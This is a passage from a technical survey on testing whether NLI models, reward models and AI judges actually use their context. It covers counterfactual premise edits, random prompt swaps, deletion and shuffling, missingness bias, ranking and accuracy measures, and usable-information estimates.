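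| Original label | Label after the edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Weakener | Strengthener | 76% |
| Strengthener | Weakener | 75% |

The six SNLI rows average 73%. The word-sequence classifier, which also saw the full input, scored 16% on the edited SNLI examples and 24.3% on the others. Both scores are below chance, as expected from a model that keeps giving its old answers. So the full-input models had learned to use context, even though their training data was full of shortcuts.

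They didn't always use it successfully. When an edit turned a neutral example into an entailment, the model was right only 42% of the time, and many of its predictions stayed neutral. The model may have kept treating the crowdworkers' added details as a sign of neutrality even after the new premise confirmed them. Srikanth and Rudinger also found a small cluster of δ-NLI examples in which the model stayed highly confident in the old label, which they attribute to strong shortcuts.

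It's hard to tell how much shortcuts contributed to the drop from 91% on the ordinary SNLI test to 73% on the edited examples. The edited sentences may also have been less like the training data, since few photo captions describe an ox in the Sahara. Edits that left the label unchanged would help separate these explanations, but every edit in this experiment changed the label.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, applied the same reasoning to multiple-choice tests. They took questions from six commonsense datasets on which language models often beat guessing when they see only the answer options. They then searched for pairs of questions that could share the same two options but have different right answers. For example, both questions in a pair offer "the sun" and "the rain", but "the sun" is the right answer to one and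 "the rain" to the other. A model that uses only the options can't beat chance on such pairs.

This produced 820 questions. Twelve language models ranked almost the same on them as on the original data. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of worked examples in the prompt. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models owed its high rank mainly to the shortcut. Their result supports the ranking, but it is less informative about any one model's behavior, because the order could also stay the same if all twelve relied on the options to a similar degree.

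### Premises swapped in from other examples

Writing edits by hand limits how many models and datasets researchers can test. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues automated the edits. They took examples for which a model had predicted entailment or contradiction, replaced the premise with one from a random other example in the same dataset, and counted how often the prediction changed. They did this with five random premises per example. Two unrelated sentences should normally be neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. They excluded examples the model had already called neutral because the right answer for these would usually stay the same.

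The method works for any task that has a default answer for unrelated inputs. In paraphrase detection, the default is "not a paraphrase", and in reading comprehension it is "no answer". Elazar and colleagues covered these two tasks as well as language inference and questions about images, using ten datasets and 15 models in all. They swapped half of each pair instead of deleting it because a model trained on pairs may behave oddly when half is missing.

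To check that the swaps worked, the researchers read 50 swapped examples from each dataset. The swap made the model's original prediction wrong in 92% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset. They had wanted to include SNLI, but only 70% of its swapped pairs were neutral. SNLI's captions often describe the same few kinds of people, so a random premise about a man pointing at a chalkboard can contradict a hypothesis about a person hiking over rough ground.

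The results below are for fine-tuned text models. The last column is the range across models.

| Dataset | Task | Most frequent answer | Best partial-input baseline | Predictions changed by swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Language inference | 52.7% | 63.2% | 97.0–100% |
| WANLI | Language inference | 48.3% | 55.7% | 97.8–99.8% |
| MultiNLI | Language inference | 35.4% | 61.7% | 46.9–81.8% |
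| QQP | Paraphrase detection | 63.2% | 78.8% | 97.1–99.9% |
| PAWS | Paraphrase detection | 55.8% | 58.6% | 78.7–100% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | 33.4% | 98.5% | 97.6–99.5% |
| NewsQA | Reading comprehension | 28.8% | 96.8% | 98.9–99.7% |

MultiNLI stands out. The lowest figure, 46.9%, comes from a version of the language model T5 that had barely learned the task, scoring 60.9% with both sentences and 56.4% with the hypothesis alone. But DeBERTa-large, the most accurate of the fine-tuned models at 91.3%, also kept its original prediction of entailment or contradiction for 31% of the swaps, in which the researchers replaced the premise with one about something else.

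This doesn't necessarily contradict Srikanth and Rudinger's result, because the two experiments put models in different situations. An edited premise still has a clear relation to the hypothesis, but a random one usually has none. A model could use the premise when it is relevant and rely on clues in the hypothesis when it isn't. MultiNLI's neutral hypotheses also do little to teach a model how to handle unrelated sentences, because crowdworkers wrote them while looking at the premise.

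A further experiment supports this explanation. Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired sentences, labeled neutral, to MultiNLI's training data and fine-tuned T5-large again. Swaps now changed 99.7% of its predictions, up from 71.5%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The training data still contained all the original examples and their clues. However, the new model may only have learned to recognize unrelated sentences, which doesn't require it to use a related premise any better.

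PAWS has the opposite combination. A model that saw only one of its two sentences did hardly better than always giving the most frequent answer, yet RoBERTa-large classified 21% of the swapped pairs as paraphrases. One possible reason is that models trained on PAWS rarely see two sentences about different subjects, because its pairs are made by scrambling words and the two sentences share most of their vocabulary.

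Misleading baselines make the models in the reading comprehension rows appear to resist a very large shortcut. To build a question-only test, the researchers inserted the right answer at a random place in a passage from another example. A model might spot the answer because it doesn't belong there. DeBERTa-large scored 98.5% on this version of SQuAD 2.0 and 89.6% on the ordinary task, so the supposedly partial input was easier than the full one. QQP is a better example of a dataset with a sizable shortcut where models still nearly always respond to a swap.

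On VQA v2, a dataset of questions about images, replacing the picture changed 65.1% of the BLIP model's answers, and replacing the question changed 89.6%. Some of the unchanged answers were probably correct, since "no" can be right for both the original picture and its replacement.

Elazar and colleagues also tested models that learned the task from a few examples in their instructions, including GPT-3. As they gave GPT-3 more MultiNLI examples, its accuracy rose from 53.7% with none to 77.4% with nine, but the share of its predictions that changed after a swap fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed that fall. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had seen the benchmark and its labels in training. Such exposure can't fully explain the fall, because the same model changed its predictions after nearly all the swaps when it had no examples.

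### An available shortcut and a used one

A strong baseline is evidence that the data contains a shortcut. An experimenter can test whether a trained model $M$ uses it by giving $M$ the same sentence or response $v$ with two different contexts, $u$ and $u'$, and comparing $M(u, v)$ with $M(u', v)$. Any change in the output then comes from the context.

A model can also learn a shortcut without always relying on it. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on questions from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The gain without video shows that the model learned patterns in the text, but not how often those patterns, rather than the video, determine its answer when it has both.

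Some models rely on shortcuts that no baseline trained on the dataset would find, because the models learned them elsewhere. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave three large language models inference questions about named people, places and things, with each premise changed so that it no longer implied the hypothesis. For example, where the hypothesis was that George Bush is a politician from Texas, they changed the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" to "George Bush resided in Texas". They also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true. When a model labelled the hypothesis true, it was 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly label it as implied by the premise.

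This habit strongly affected accuracy. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on examples where relying on memorized facts gave the correct label and 10.8 where it gave the wrong one. The same bias appeared in models that had only been pretrained on text, so McKenna and colleagues attribute it to pretraining. An AI judge could have a similar fault and reward a response for being true even if it doesn't answer the question. A partial-input baseline trained on the test data might not reveal this.

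A strong partial-input score may not mean there is a shortcut. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science. The researchers then read 180 chains of reasoning from three of the models. Some showed crude tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, or worked out what the question must have been. When models tried to reconstruct an ARC question, their version matched the real one 83% of the time if they got the answer right and 9% of the time if they got it wrong.

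*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, tries to distinguish crude tricks from sensible inference. It has models guess the missing question, and an AI judge compares each guess with the real one. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, although the reasoning chains in Balepur and colleagues' experiment passed several standard checks.

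### What edits and swaps can miss

Researchers increasingly use language models to write the edits that Srikanth and Rudinger wrote by hand. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) instructs a model to keep the hypothesis and change the premise as little as possible so that a different label becomes correct. Such edits can go wrong. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), people checked 100 pieces of evidence that a language model had altered to change the verdict on a claim, and judged that 88% matched the intended label and 92% were plausible and free of giveaways. If 12% of the labels in a test are wrong, a model that reads every word correctly will seem to fail on those examples. Giveaways can instead help a model reach the new label without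 understanding the edit.

Random swaps require no new writing, but unrelated text is easy to notice. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could score almost perfectly by checking whether the two sentences share words. Such a model would fail on pairs that share words but differ in meaning. Feng and colleagues' classifier, which is given one noun from the premise, would also change its output on many swaps, because a new premise usually ends in a different noun. If a swap changes a model's output, some part of the context affects that output, but the model may not have understood the context.

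The swap test also leaves out every example the model first called neutral, so it can't detect a model that ignores the premise only in those cases. A model that always gives the same answer gets no meaningful score. For these reasons, Elazar and colleagues recommend reporting the swap results alongside ordinary accuracy.

Even a well-made edit may not show what a model is responding to. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data mention no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word could be detecting doctors or men, and no example from those data can show which. Edits have the same limitation if they always change two features together, such as a prompt's topic and its vocabulary. Lee and colleagues want researchers to examine models' internal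 workings as well, but none of the four common families of methods they compare yet meets all their standards for reliable explanations.

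## How should a prompt be removed, replaced or scrambled?

To find out whether a reward model or AI judge uses the prompt, an experimenter changes the prompt and keeps the response. Different changes test different things. Suppose a user writes, "My train leaves at 3:40 and takes 50 minutes. When does it arrive?" and the response is "Your train arrives at 4:30."

| Operation | What the grader sees in place of the prompt |
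|---|---|
| Prompt deletion | Nothing |
| Placeholder | Blank tokens filling the same space, or a note such as "question missing" |
| Generic prompt | "Please respond." |
| Random prompt swap | "Write a short poem about autumn." |
| Swap with a similar prompt | "My train arrives at 3:40 and takes 50 minutes. When did it leave?" |
| Swap with an equally long prompt | "Which vegetables can I plant in October if my garden gets little sun?" |
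| Related task | "What could I read on a 50-minute train journey?" |
| Changed numbers | "My train leaves at 3:40 and takes 35 minutes. When does it arrive?" |
| Paraphrase | "If I catch the 3:40 train and the trip lasts 50 minutes, what time will I get there?" |
| Shuffled words | "arrive takes 3:40 does minutes My 50 leaves it train When at and" |

### Taking the prompt away

Deleting the prompt measures how the response scores by itself. Without the prompt, even a careful grader has no reason to prefer "Your train arrives at 4:30" to "Your train arrives at 4:20," because neither response shows which time is right.

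Deletion also shortens the input and moves every word of the response to an earlier position. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) studied a model that predicts sentiment from text, sound and video, and compared deleting a word before the model read the text with hiding it after the model had encoded the text. The measured effects of the two methods agreed moderately for the strength of the sentiment and only weakly for the probability of each class. Hiding a word after encoding keeps the other words in position, but the word has already affected their encodings.

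A placeholder keeps the response in its original position. For recordings and pictures, the equivalent is silence or a black image. But a placeholder only works as intended if the model has learned that it means "no information". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned this by training to fill in words hidden behind a mask token. Ordinary language models, which learn to predict the next word, have no such token, so padding or zeros are unfamiliar input to them. Black pixels also carry information, as *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) points out. Its method instead blocks the model's attention to the hidden part, which an experimenter can't do with a judge available only through a company's interface.

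A note such as "question missing" also alerts the judge to the gap. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether language models can tell which parts of a document someone has removed. Marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised their scores by 41.9% on average. A judge that sees such a note may mark every response down or decline to grade it, and neither reaction would show how the judge uses the prompt when it is present.

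A generic prompt looks more like normal input. It shows how a response scores when the user asks for nothing in particular, and because every response gets the same prompt, differences between their scores can't come from differences between prompts. But "Please respond." is still a request, and some responses, such as a train's arrival time, are odd replies to it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used "Please respond.", "Write something." and an empty prompt, and caution that a fixed instruction may also take the model outside its usual range of inputs. Trying several generic prompts at least shows whether the result depends on the wording.

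### Giving the response another prompt

Replacing the prompt with a random one tests whether the score depends on the response matching its prompt. A grader can pass this test by noticing a difference in topic, such as between a train and a poem about autumn. The swap also changes the prompt's length and the kind of task. To control for length, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski drew random prompts within 10% of the original's word count.

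Swapping in a similar prompt is a harder test than swapping in a random one. An experimenter can search the dataset for prompts that share the most words with the original, or that are closest in meaning according to a language model. The similar prompt in the table has the same numbers and subject as the original, but its correct answer is 2:50, so the grader has to read what the user is asking. The response may still be a fair answer to the new prompt, so it is worth reading a sample by hand. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that scores fell much less under prompts that asked for part of the original request, or for more than it, than under random ones.

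A related task keeps the subject and changes what the user wants. Datasets seldom contain suitable prompts, so a language model usually writes them. This creates a problem that is easiest to see by splitting the score, as before, into $f(x)$ for the prompt, $g(y)$ for the response and $h(x, y)$ for how they fit together. If $x'$ is the new prompt, the drop in score is:

$$r(x, y) - r(x', y) = \big[f(x) - f(x')\big] + \big[h(x, y) - h(x', y)\big]$$

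Replacing the prompt while keeping the response cancels the response-only term $g$ from the score difference, but not the prompt-only term $f$. With random swaps, the differences in $f$ average out over many examples because the new prompts come from the same set as the originals. They may not average out with prompts written by a language model, which may get higher or lower scores whatever the response.

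Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked whether the prompts themselves affect the score. They scored one stock reply, which thanks the user for the question and promises to help, under the original prompt and its replacements. With random replacements, the original prompt scored highest about as often as expected by chance. With three related tasks as replacements, it would score highest 25% of the time by chance, but for two of seven reward models it did so 43% and 47% of the time. For those two models, the prompts themselves caused part of the drop in score after replacement. Comparing two responses under each prompt avoids this problem, because $f$, which depends only on the prompt, cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

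Changing the numbers in a prompt leaves nearly everything else in place. If the journey time is changed to 35 minutes, the train arrives at 4:15 and the original response is wrong, so a grader that checks the details should lower its score. Replacing numbers at random, as Xu and colleagues did with mathematics problems, can produce nonsense such as a train that leaves at 3:90. If the response quotes the old numbers, a grader can detect the mismatch without doing any arithmetic.

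Paraphrasing the prompt serves as a control, because the response is still correct and its score should barely change. If paraphrases change scores as much as swaps do, we can learn little from the swaps about whether the response fits the prompt. However, the control may not cover the hardest prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model reword 519 prompts, and it produced no valid paraphrase for 50 of them. Those 50 had a median length of 113 words, compared with 40 for the rest.

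### Shuffling the words

Shuffling a prompt keeps every word but destroys the order, which tests whether the grader needs more than the vocabulary. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled the premises and hypotheses of language inference datasets. They made 100 versions of each example, with no word in its original position, and gave them to models trained on ordinary sentences.

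A model given scrambled sentences might treat them as meaningless and answer "neutral" every time. It might fail to interpret them and answer at random. Or it might ignore word order and give the same answer as for the originals. The models tested came closest to ignoring word order. For example, RoBERTa-large still predicted a contradiction when one scrambled sentence contained "weren't" and the other "were". But the models weren't simply counting words, because they sometimes got a scrambled version right after getting the original wrong.

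The best-known figure from this work is that RoBERTa-large, which scored 90.6% on MultiNLI, correctly labeled at least one of 100 scrambled versions for 98.7% of the examples. A model guessing at random among three labels would also be right at least once in 100 tries for practically every example. Sinha and colleagues respond, correctly, that the models' predictions were far from random, but the 98.7% figure doesn't show this.

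A grader can ignore word order and still use the prompt. Most people could guess the question from "3:40", "50", "minutes", "train" and "arrive". If shuffling the words leaves the score unchanged but swapping in a random prompt lowers it, the grader is probably using the prompt's words but not their order.

### When the input is strange

Reward models are normally trained and used on prompts followed by responses. If deleting the prompt changes the score, the change may come from the missing information or from the input being unlike anything the model was trained on. Researchers working on image classifiers encountered this problem years earlier.

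In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of photos to find out which parts a classifier relied on. ResNet-50, a standard network, labeled a photo of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. When they hid a random half of each photo, the network's predictions across the dataset shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as mazes and cartons. The network was classifying the pattern of black squares, which Jain and colleagues call missingness bias.

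They largely avoided it by using a vision transformer, a network that reads an image as a set of small patches, and dropping the unwanted patches instead of painting them black. The network mostly kept its prediction or switched to a related one. Today's reward models are also transformers, but the comparison isn't exact because the remaining patches of a photo keep their position labels, whereas deleting a prompt moves the whole response to the start of the input.

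The choice of filler matters for language models as well. *OmniTrace* (2026) hid randomly chosen text passages from a model and measured how much worse it predicted its own answer. Replacing a passage with blank tokens raised prediction loss by 0.03 nats per token. Replacing it with an average of the model's word representations raised the loss by 1.70 nats regardless of which passage was hidden, so the larger figure measures the damage done by the filler.

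Even a formatting mistake can have a large effect. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left out the special token that marks the end of the text, the average drop under random prompts shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the five main reward models that use such a token. An experimenter who made this mistake could conclude that a model hardly used the prompt.

A model can also keep the same answer when its input no longer makes sense. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues used a method they call input reduction. They repeatedly removed the word that seemed to matter least from questions a model had answered, stopping before the answer changed. When a question about what Tesla had spent Astor's money on was reduced to the word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.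 On the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, the shortened questions averaged 2.3 words. People's scores for word overlap with the right answer fell from 81 on the full questions to 32 on the shortened ones.

The procedure shows that high confidence on a mutilated input is weak evidence of understanding. Because it searches for words that the model can do without, we can't conclude that a model would keep its answer after most deletions. The models had never learned to be unsure about mutilated inputs. When Feng and colleagues trained them to be, the shortest questions that kept the answer grew to about 5 words on average, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall.

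With real data it is hard to separate strangeness from lost information, because nobody knows how much the output should depend on the missing part. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, got around this with simulated people who repeatedly chose among four options and received rewards. Xie trained networks to predict each person's next choice from their past choices and rewards, then edited the rewards in the record. These are the increases in prediction loss, in nats per choice, when the simulated people based their choices on rewards:

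| Network | Another person's rewards | Rewards deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.502 | 0.470 |
| Transformer | 0.094 | 0.220 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 0.206 | 0.152 |

The Transformer reacted more strongly to deletion and the other two networks to replacement, so the ranking of the networks depends on the edit. When the actual decision rule was given another person's rewards, its loss rose by 2.060 nats, far more than any network's. In another version, the simulated people ignored rewards, yet deleting the rewards still raised the Transformer's loss by 0.257. Xie concludes that deletion, placeholders and replacement are "not interchangeable definitions of ablation".

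### Retraining on what is left

One remedy is to train a new model on the reduced input so that the input is familiar to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photo with an average color, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New copies of the network, trained from scratch on the damaged photos, reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on damaged photos.

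However, a retrained network is a partial-input baseline, so it tests the data rather than the original model, a limitation that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that accuracy may stay high after removal because the same information appears elsewhere in the input. For example, if the prompt and the response both give the journey time as 50 minutes, retraining without the prompt may not reduce accuracy, even though the original reward model always used the number in the prompt.

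Xie's simulation used both approaches. LLaMA's loss was 0.392 when trained and run with rewards, and 0.475 when trained and run without them. When the model trained with rewards received another person's rewards instead, its loss rose to 0.586. Past choices could make up for most of the missing rewards, but the model that had learned to use rewards still did worse when they were wrong.

Scores after retraining can mislead in other ways. Hooker and colleagues used them to rank methods intended to identify the most important pixels. A better method should produce a larger drop in accuracy when a new network is trained without the pixels it identifies. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that processing that added no information about the model could often improve a method's ranking. They trace this to a bias in favor of blurry masks.

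Retraining a large reward model for every test is also expensive, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) notes that retraining is impossible for models available only through a company's interface. One alternative it lists is averaging the output over many plausible replacements for the missing part. Scoring each response under several random prompts is similar and avoids blank inputs, but it gives the grader prompts that clash with the response.

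### Restated prompts and open contradictions

Suppose the response had been "Leaving at 3:40 and traveling for 50 minutes, your train arrives at 4:30." Deleting the prompt would remove almost no information, because the response repeats both numbers and makes the question obvious. A grader could still check the sum and give full marks, so an unchanged score wouldn't show that the grader ignores prompts. Worked solutions in mathematics often restate the problem, which may be one reason removing the question had little effect on Xu and colleagues' reward models.

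Changing the numbers in the prompt can show whether a grader relies on the response's own copy of them. If the journey in the prompt is changed to 35 minutes, a grader that relies on the copy will still approve 4:30, while one that compares the response with the prompt will not. An experimenter can also report results separately for responses that restate the prompt and those that don't.

Swapping in another prompt creates the opposite problem by adding information that conflicts with the response, which is easier to detect than missing information. *AbsenceBench* suggests this may be because transformers attend to particular tokens, and a missing passage leaves none to attend to. A wrong prompt does contain tokens to attend to, and many of them don't match the response.

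A grader might judge grammar and subtract 5 points if the response is off topic. Replacing the prompt with a request for a poem would lower the score of "Your train arrives at 4:30" by 5 points, while deleting the prompt would change nothing, because the response would have no topic to depart from. This grader uses the prompt, yet it gives the same score to 4:30 and 4:20 when the user asks about the train. Preference pairs and best-of-n mostly involve responses that are on topic, so a grader can react strongly to random swaps and still not use the prompt in the comparisons that matter. Replacing the prompt with a similar one or changing its numbers tests those comparisons better, because the response then conflicts with the prompt in details rather than topic.

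This may also explain seemingly inconsistent results. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a wrong question did more harm than a missing one, as we would expect if the reward models responded to conflicts between the question and the solution but didn't otherwise depend on the question.

### Five ways to measure the effect

After choosing an edit, the experimenter must decide what to measure. Suppose four responses to the train question are, from best to worst, "Your train arrives at 4:30" (A), "Around half past four" (B), "Your train arrives at 4:20" (C) and "Trains are often late" (D). Three imaginary reward models each give A the same score under the original prompt, and likewise for B, C and D, but a prompt swap affects each model's scores differently.

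| Response | Original prompt, all models | Swap, model 1 | Swap, model 2 | Swap, model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |

*Absolute score change* is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction. The *wrong-prompt margin* keeps the direction, so rises and falls can cancel. It is the average drop in score divided by $s$, the standard deviation of the original scores, which makes it possible to compare models that score on different scales:

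$$\text{margin} = \frac{1}{s} \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[r(x_i, y_i) - r(x'_i, y_i)\big]$$

For these four scores, $s$ is about 1.12. In practice, an experimenter would calculate $s$ over the whole dataset and try several wrong prompts for each response.

*Rank correlation* measures whether the responses stay in the same order. With $d_i$ as the number of places response $i$ moves, Spearman's version, for scores without ties, is:

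$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. *Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the response that people prefer gets the higher score. *Best-of-n accuracy* is how often the top-scoring response is correct. Here, we count only A as correct.

| Measure after the swap | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score change | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
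| Wrong-prompt margin | 2.7 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Pair accuracy | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| Best of four | A, correct | B, incorrect | A, correct |

Model 1 has by far the largest margin, but the swap doesn't affect its choices because every score falls by 3 and the order stays the same. Model 2 has a margin of zero because one score rises as much as another falls, but these small changes alter which response wins. Model 3 still ranks the correct response first, but the swap reverses the order of the other three, which best-of-n accuracy doesn't measure.

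The most useful measure depends on how the developer will use the scores. An equal drop in the scores of all responses to a prompt makes no difference if the reward model is only used to rank those responses, but it matters if the developer compares scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that adding a constant to every score for one prompt can change which responses a developer keeps when selecting the top 30% of a whole dataset, or everything above a fixed threshold.

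Best-of-n accuracy also depends on the candidate responses. If all four were correct, any grader would score 100% with or without the prompt. Unchanged accuracy is informative only if the grader picked correct responses more often than chance when it had the original prompt.

Whole-number ratings are another difficulty because they produce many ties. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten ratings by Claude Sonnet 5.5 for each response, 36% of pairs still tied. The judge's pair accuracy was 48% with ties counted as errors and 75% with ties excluded. If ties count as errors, removing the prompt can lower a judge's accuracy just by producing more ties, even if the judge reverses no preferences.

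## How well can preference labels be predicted without the prompt, and how well should they be?

Some responses, such as one that breaks off mid-sentence, are worse under almost any prompt, so a response-only baseline can beat guessing even on data without flaws. To judge whether an accuracy of 65% or 80% is too high, we need some idea of what the baseline would score on good data.

### What a perfect predictor could score

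Suppose that in 60% of pairs the same response would win under any prompt. In the other 40% the winner reverses with the prompt, and each response wins half the time. A predictor that never sees the prompt can get all the fixed pairs right but has to guess at the rest:

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

A perfect response-only predictor reaches 80% accuracy if every label is correct and the better response depends on the prompt in two pairs out of five, with each response in those pairs better for half of the prompts. If one response in each of those pairs is better for three-quarters of the prompts, the predictor can always choose it and reach 90%. Label errors lower the accuracy. If annotators mark the wrong response in one pair out of ten, the 80% becomes 74%, and even a perfect predictor that sees the prompt reaches only 90%.

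An experimenter can't calculate the 60% from an ordinary preference dataset, because each pair comes with only one prompt, but can collect human ratings of the visible part of the input instead. The floor is the score that those ratings alone would achieve. For responses, raters score each one without seeing the prompt, and the experimenter counts how often the higher-rated response in a pair is also the one that annotators preferred when they saw the prompt. The same method works for a judge of generated music that receives the music but not the request.

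Suppose the floor is 80%, and an experimenter tests four imaginary judges with and without the prompt.

| Judge | With prompt | Without prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | Recognizes general quality about as well as people do, and uses the prompt for the rest |
| B | 80% | 80% | Recognizes general quality but gains nothing from the prompt |
| C | 95% | 90% | Finds clues in the responses that the human raters missed or ignored |
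| D | 95% | 60% | Uses the prompt, but without it misses differences in quality that people notice |

Judges A and B look equally suspicious when their accuracy without the prompt is compared with 50%, although only B gains nothing from seeing the prompt. Judge C may be using legitimate clues, such as a restated question that reveals what the user asked, or spurious ones, such as the style of a language model that wrote most of the preferred responses. A blank prompt may simply disrupt judge D's scoring.

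The floor includes human raters' faults. If people favor long or confident answers regardless of the prompt, ratings of the responses alone will also reflect that bias, and a judge with the same bias will match the floor.

### The prompt's value in bits

Accuracy depends only on which response a model favors. A measure called usable information also takes into account how much probability the model puts on the right label, and it can directly quantify what the prompt adds.

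Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduce the measure with the example of an intercepted message in code. In standard information theory, the coded message holds as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. To anyone with an ordinary computer it is useless. They therefore define information relative to a set of models $\mathcal{V}$ that the observer is able to use. With $L$ for the label and $z$ for the input, the uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any model in the set can reach:

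$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(L \mid z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[z](L)\big]$$

The usable information in the input is the loss with no input minus the loss with it:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(z \to L) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(L \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(L \mid z)$$

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned this into a way to study datasets. They fine-tune one model on the real inputs and another on blanks, then compare their losses on held-out examples. To find what one part of an input adds to another, they use a conditional version from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, who had developed it to study the internal representations of neural networks. For preference data, with $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the two responses, the value of the prompt is the loss with the responses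 alone minus the loss with both:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to L \mid y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(L \mid y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(L \mid x, y)$$

In the 80% example, guessing between two responses gives a loss of 1 bit per pair. A perfect response-only predictor can identify which pairs have a fixed winner, so its loss is zero on 60% of pairs and 1 bit on each of the others, for an average of 0.4 bits. With the prompt, the loss falls to zero. The responses therefore provide 0.6 bits of information per pair, and the prompt adds 0.4. Another predictor might also be right 80% of the time but assign a probability of 80% to its choice in every pair because it can't distinguish the pairs with a fixed winner from the rest. Its loss is 0.72 bits, even though its accuracy is the same.

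Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the measure to SNLI, a language inference dataset in which many labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. These are the average amounts of information, in bits, that the language model BERT could use to predict each label.

| Label | Premise and hypothesis | Both, with the words shuffled | Hypothesis only | Premise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.19 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
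| Neutral | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| Contradiction | 1.31 | 1.22 | 0.59 | −0.02 |

The three labels are about equally common, so the full input provides about 1.19 bits of information about the label on average, and the hypothesis alone provides about 0.57. The premise alone provides none, but it adds about 0.62 bits when combined with the hypothesis. Similarly, if the preferred response is equally likely to come first or second, a model that sees only the prompt can't do better than chance at predicting which one was preferred, however much the prompt matters once the responses are visible. Training a prompt-only model therefore doesn't measure how much the prompt contributes.

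The subtraction also works for a single pair. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Peru and the responses are "Lima" and "Madrid". A response-only model might give "Lima" a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and a model with the prompt might give it 0.95. The prompt then adds $\log_2(0.95/0.5)$, or about 0.93 bits, of information on that pair. Averaging these values within each type of request would show where the prompt matters most. A negative value means the model did worse with the extra input, possibly because the label is wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues examined the ten examples with the lowest values in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and judged some to be mislabeled.

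The result depends on which models are in $\mathcal{V}$. If a small model can't check whether a proof solves the problem, the problem will seem to add no information. Overtraining also distorts the estimate. After ten training passes through SNLI, accuracy was only slightly below its peak, but the measured information was at its lowest because the models had become less sure of the right labels.

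### Should any single feature predict the label?

We can't tell from a value in bits whether the information in the responses should be there. Researchers in language processing have disagreed about this since at least 2021, when Gardner, Merrill and colleagues proposed a strict rule in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the label, so every simple correlation is spurious.

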